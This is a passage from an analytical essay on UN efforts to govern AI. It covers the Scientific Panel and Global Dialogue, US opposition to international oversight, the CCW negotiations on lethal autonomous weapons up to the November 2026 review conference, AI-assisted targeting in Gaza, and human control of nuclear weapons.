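
The Panel presented its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Governments, companies, academics and civil society groups attended. In his opening speech, Guterres named safety, human rights, capacity and transparency as four priorities (杨, 2026, *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all*). He also said that "an experiment is being run on our own societies, without a plan" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *UN Chief Urges Global Oversight of AI*).

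The meeting's formal product is a summary by its co-chairs, El Salvador and Estonia. Governments did not negotiate a declaration, because resolution 79/325 does not require one. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, have the harder task of seeking agreement among governments on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact. The Panel's next annual report should be ready by then, and Guterres will have left office.

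The November committee vote was partly an early dispute over this process. Russia, which opposes supranational oversight of AI, wrote the draft. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft's supporters wanted to build their digital future without certain countries and corporations dictating to them. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, objected that Russia was trying to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun, EconoTimes reported. Canada, Australia and New Zealand called their objections mainly procedural.

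Most of the 57 countries that voted against Russia's draft had welcomed the Panel in February, so their votes are poor evidence of hostility to the Panel itself. Zambia's abstention may matter more. Its delegate said that poorer countries had no secure funding to take part properly in the New York meeting, and Guterres wanted the meeting most for those countries. The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December.

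### A few countries and companies

Guterres defends the new bodies mainly as a response to concentrated power. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he said a handful of companies and countries held the power of AI while most developing nations were "out in the cold", and warned against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". In New Delhi a year later, he said AI's future could not be left to "the whims of a few billionaires", according to Global Issues' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026).

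He made the same argument at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Global Issues' *Guterres: AI must be shaped by 'all of humanity'* (2026) quotes him as saying that "every nation needs a seat at the table". He pointed out that a third of humanity was still offline and that computing power, expertise and investment were concentrated in a few places. China, the host country, was one of those places, but it was also among the countries that had nominated centres for the capacity network, so it could present itself as part of the solution.

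Having a say in AI governance does not give a country computing power. Guterres addressed that problem in *Innovative Voluntary Financing Options for Artificial Intelligence Capacity-Building* (UN, 2025), a report to the General Assembly. The UN's *Objective 5.9* page shows that governments had requested the report in the Compact, where they stressed private and philanthropic funding. In 2024, 59 per cent of Member States and 84 per cent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

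The report sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" countries with unreliable electricity and few experts to "AI developers" that build their own large models. It aims for every country to have a minimum of computing power, data and skills, and to be able to adapt models that others have trained. Private investors are unlikely to pay for this in the two lowest tiers, because the returns are too low for the risk. For those tiers, the report suggests a little local computing power and rented cloud services, funded by taxes, philanthropy or aid.

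The fund's aim is modest. If Guterres raised his $3 billion and divided it equally among the 118 countries outside the seven initiatives, each would get roughly $25 million. That would buy about 850 of Nvidia's H100 chips at around $30,000 each, with nothing left for buildings or electricity. A training run at the old American reporting threshold would use about 35 times as many chips for months. The fund could help a health ministry adapt an existing model to local languages, but it could not create a competitor to OpenAI. Countries that rent cloud services will often rent them from the few companies whose power Guterres wants to reduce.

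### Washington's objection

The United States changed its position on UN work on AI under President Trump. In March 2024 it had led the General Assembly's first resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, which was backed by more than 120 other countries and passed without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). On 24 September 2025, Trump's adviser Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI, as *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reports. He said that "bureaucratic management" was not the way to a flourishing future.

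American officials also argue that AI will decide economic and strategic competition this century, so a country in the lead should not let others slow it down. They say the UN should stick to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that the United States does not see the UN as the venue for managing AI and wants countries to keep control of their own policies.

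"Centralized control" is the wrong description of the Panel and the Dialogue. The Panel is not allowed to recommend policies, and no government has to act on what it hears at the Dialogue in Geneva. But the Americans are right that there is a larger ambition. Guterres called for a global system of AI governance in his opening speech there, and a shared assessment of the risks is a natural first step towards shared rules. The United States could still refuse to join any treaty that followed. The more realistic risk for it is that other countries might agree on standards without it, which American companies would then have to meet to sell abroad.

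### Overlap with the International AI Safety Report

The Panel followed a similar effort, the International AI Safety Report, which governments backed after the Bletchley summit. About 100 experts published its first full edition in January 2025, and Bengio also chairs that report. The International AI Safety Report had already described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which is essentially the timing problem in the Panel's preliminary report. Given this overlap, a minister might reasonably ask why both are needed.

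The Safety Report covers the risks of general-purpose AI, while the Panel also covers benefits and subjects such as farming, education and culture. They also differ in standing, since about 30 countries nominated advisers to the Safety Report, whereas the whole General Assembly could vote on the Panel. Hadrien Pouget, Claire Dennis and colleagues argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that no single institution could do all the work of assessing those risks, and that a broad UN process should run alongside a narrower independent one.

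I find this persuasive for the annual reports but less so for the briefs. A government that distrusts a process begun in Britain may accept the same finding from a panel it helped to appoint. But when something goes wrong with a frontier system, few people understand it well enough to write about it quickly, and both bodies would be asking for their time.

### What a panel without powers can change

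The Panel has responded to the complaint that it only describes problems. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, it said that direct policy recommendations could compromise the report's scientific neutrality and keep it from being widely accepted internationally.

The UN committee on atomic radiation, which the Advisory Body named as a model, is a good precedent. The General Assembly created it in 1955, when people were worried about fallout from nuclear tests. It had no power over any state, but its reports gave governments on both sides of the Cold War a common account of the danger, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere. The climate panel is a less encouraging one. Its first report, in 1990, helped bring about a treaty within two years, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half.

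Guterres has explained why information may not be enough. He argued against voluntary pauses partly because nobody could verify them, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), and said that slowing AI down when the risks became too great would take "more than good intentions". The Panel can tell governments that the risks are growing, but it cannot check whether a company has slowed down. It also cannot make a company hand over its records after an incident, so its next brief will depend on what the people involved are willing to share.

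## The campaign to ban autonomous weapons by 2026

Guterres called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018, years before he endorsed an AI agency or proposed a scientific panel. In 2023 he asked states to agree on a treaty by 2026. States discuss these weapons separately from the Scientific Panel's work, in talks where a single country can block a treaty.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

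The UN describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify, select and attack a target, causing loss of life, without a human operator intervening. Dominican Republic Post's *Why have UN efforts to regulate 'killer robots' stalled?* (2026), a reprint from Al Jazeera, explains that people give the system a "target profile" before deployment, which describes what it should attack. Its sensors then search for a match, and when the software finds one, the weapon fires without anyone having chosen the particular person it kills.

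A weapon can do this without AI. For decades, navies have had guns that shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly.

Software that only recommends targets doesn't fit the description, because a person still decides whether to strike. Most drones in today's wars don't fit it either. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) cites a UN figure that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, but notes that people still control the drones remotely. Campaigners say armies have already tested or used autonomous weapons in Ukraine and Gaza, though not yet on a large scale. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to make drones more autonomous, because a drone that loses its radio link is useless unless it can finish the attack alone.

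### What Guterres wanted banned

In September 2018 Guterres told the General Assembly that the prospect of machines with the discretion and power to take human life was "morally repugnant". Two months later, at a technology conference in Lisbon, he said international law should ban them.

In his Security Council speech in July 2023, Guterres called on states to finish negotiating a binding treaty by 2026. The demand appeared two days later in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief on how the UN should deal with war and other threats to security. The treaty would prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that work without human control or oversight and that no army could use in compliance with international humanitarian law, which protects civilians and limits how armies fight. The brief asked states to regulate all other autonomous weapons, which would presumably include the naval guns.

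The proposed prohibition joins two conditions with "and". If a weapon must meet both, the treaty would ban only weapons that are already illegal to use. In the same speech, Guterres also endorsed a broader ban on all lethal autonomous weapons without human control, and his talk of "killer robots" suggests the broader version too. A narrow ban would be a much smaller change than the slogan implies, but it could still be useful, because states disagree about which weapons the law already forbids and a treaty could settle some of those disputes.

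In October 2023 Guterres issued a joint appeal with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), repeating the 2026 deadline. They urged states to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot predict, such as those controlled by machine-learning software. For other autonomous weapons, they said states should limit the targets, the places and times of use and the scale of force, and ensure that a person could step in and switch the weapon off. They also called the autonomous targeting of humans a moral line that the world must not cross. The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported a renewed call in August 2026, with a warning that "we are now dangerously close" to crossing such a line.

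### The treaty with a veto for everyone

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The treaty has separate protocols for particular weapons, and 128 countries are party to it. In 1995, member countries used it to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had put them into wide use. Campaigners want a similarly early ban on autonomous weapons.

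The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a negotiation before it begins. A new protocol would bind only the countries that joined it, so Russia could have let the others negotiate and stayed out. It presumably objects because a treaty with broad support would also put pressure on countries outside it, by stigmatizing weapons they want to build.

No country has a veto in the General Assembly, which has adopted three resolutions on autonomous weapons by very large majorities. The vote counts come from UN News' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots’* (2026), the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations* page and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

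| General Assembly vote | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

Russia voted against all three resolutions. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. Israel abstained in 2024 and voted against in 2025, while China abstained in both years. Support in the committee that votes on disarmament texts before the full Assembly rose from 156 countries in 2025 to 163 in 2026, according to two notices from Stop Killer Robots, an alliance of campaign groups (*156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* and *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

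In the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), countries only noted Guterres's call for a treaty with prohibitions and regulations, and asked the CCW's parties to finish a list of possible elements for an agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". A government could support that and still oppose every rule proposed later, so these votes were not for a ban.

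### Geneva, November 2026

The parties finished their preparatory text on 5 September 2026, after years of work by a Dutch-led group of experts. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that all 128 countries had agreed to it as a first step towards possible treaty talks. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. On 4 September, *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported that diplomats doubted the two countries would accept any international rules.

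The decision fell to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. In a video message, Guterres called on delegates to "move towards negotiating" a binding instrument with clear prohibitions and restrictions. In 2023 he had wanted those negotiations finished by 2026, but they had not yet begun when the conference opened.

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day. In *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, says the dispute was over the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted an agenda, and delegates met informally all week to get around Russia's veto. The United States then proposed five years of talks on voluntary guidelines.

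Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Løvold reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority of the conference at first backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. A dozen states supported a one-year deadline, which the Red Cross and Guterres also wanted.

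Russia and the United States resisted binding rules, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel did too (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol.

Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, which funds and campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the last night is detailed, and Rauf's matches it on the main changes. The majority first gave up the promise of a protocol. Under the draft at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions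 was gone.

Negotiators announced the deal at 4:30 a.m. on 21 November. States will spend 2027 and 2028 working on an instrument that may or may not be binding, and government experts will report in 2028. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted a treaty had softened their position because they feared leaving without any agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that it might fall short, given that Guterres had hoped for a binding deal this year.

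The outcome seems mostly a failure. The parties have kept a forum that includes most of the major military powers, which has some value, but Russia and the United States can block a binding text again in 2028. Three days after this outcome, Guterres called for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty, according to *U.N. urges responsible AI use and safeguards against autonomous weapons* (Deeb, 2026).

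Supporters could also leave the CCW. Countries frustrated by the need for consensus did so to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and in 2017 a UN conference that could decide by majority adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Løvold thinks that governments serious about AI weapons must now look outside the CCW. Rauf expects them to wait and see what happens over the next two years. A treaty made outside the CCW could be much stronger, but it would probably start without the countries that build the most advanced weapons.

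### Whether the law of war is already enough

Opponents of a treaty argue that the law of war already covers every weapon. Armies must distinguish fighters from civilians, and they must not attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. A weapon that cannot meet these rules is unlawful even without its own treaty. American diplomats have also argued since at least 2018 that autonomy could make attacks more precise and save civilian lives. Even the countries that supported the 2025 resolution accepted that new technology could protect civilians better in some circumstances. The view that existing law is enough nearly shaped the mandate in Geneva, where one draft suggested that a new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" that law.

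The other objection is that a ban would restrain only the governments that obey it. The mine treaty partly supports this. More than 160 countries joined, but Russia, China and the United States never did, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave because they feared Russia. Yet the treaty also nearly ended the legal trade in anti-personnel mines and led its members to destroy tens of millions of them.

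Autonomous weapons would be harder to police than mines. A drone that needs its pilot's approval to fire can look identical to one that does not, and a software update can turn one into the other. Anna Hehir of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, told NPR that individuals and criminal groups can easily buy or even build some autonomous weapons. She meant this as a reason to act quickly, but it also raises doubt that a treaty between governments would keep the weapons from everyone else. A treaty could still make large manufacturers and exporters more careful.

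The Red Cross answers that existing law depends on human judgment. Its legal adviser Georgia Hinds told NPR that leaving life-and-death decisions to an algorithm is an ethical problem, "not something that you can fix with better technology". She added that the commander must make sure an attack is lawful and answer for it afterwards, because "you cannot hold a machine accountable for a violation of the law."

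Her moral argument will not persuade someone who thinks that reducing civilian deaths matters more than whether a person or a machine chose the target. The argument about accountability is harder to dismiss. A court can usually convict a person of a war crime only if he meant to commit it or knew what would happen. If a commander sends out a weapon that unexpectedly attacks a bus, he may have had no such intent or knowledge, and the programmer probably had none either. The attack would still be illegal under existing law, but there might be nobody to punish.

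This problem is serious for a weapon that searches a city for people but slight for a gun that fires at missiles over open sea. The difference is a good reason to prohibit some systems and regulate others, as Guterres proposed. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, made a similar proposal just before the conference, calling for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any whose effects their users cannot understand, predict, explain and control.

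### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that people approved the strikes but sometimes spent only about 20 seconds on a target, even though they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said its analysts checked every target independently.

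Guterres responded two days later that he was "deeply troubled" by reports that the army was using AI to help identify targets, particularly in crowded residential areas. He said no part of a life-and-death decision should be left to "the cold calculation of algorithms".

That principle covers much more than the treaty he had asked for. If the reports were right, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because an officer approved each strike, and neither a ban nor the rules under discussion in Geneva would have covered it. But an officer with 20 seconds can do little more than trust the machine. A treaty that requires human control without specifying how much time and information the person needs would allow the same practice with autonomous weapons.

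States discuss targeting software separately, as part of military AI in general. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal exchanges on military AI in Geneva, the United Nations reported. Israel, Russia and the United States were among the five states that voted against.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

In July 2023 Guterres urged states to agree that human agency and control are essential for nuclear weapons and "should never be ...". Software might mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch a response, or leaders might have only minutes to assess a false warning from it.

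Several nuclear powers have accepted at least part of this. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of all actions critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should retain control over that decision. It was the first such joint statement by their countries' leaders, but it was not legally binding and provided no way to verify compliance.

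In December 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution that sought to make the principle a demand on all states, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against it. The three Western powers had not necessarily changed their minds about who should launch a missile. The resolution called for human control and oversight of the whole system of nuclear command and communications, "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", and none of the three has accepted elimination on terms set by the Assembly. The resolution also covered AI that sorts warning data long before anyone decides to fire, which the statement in Lima did not mention.
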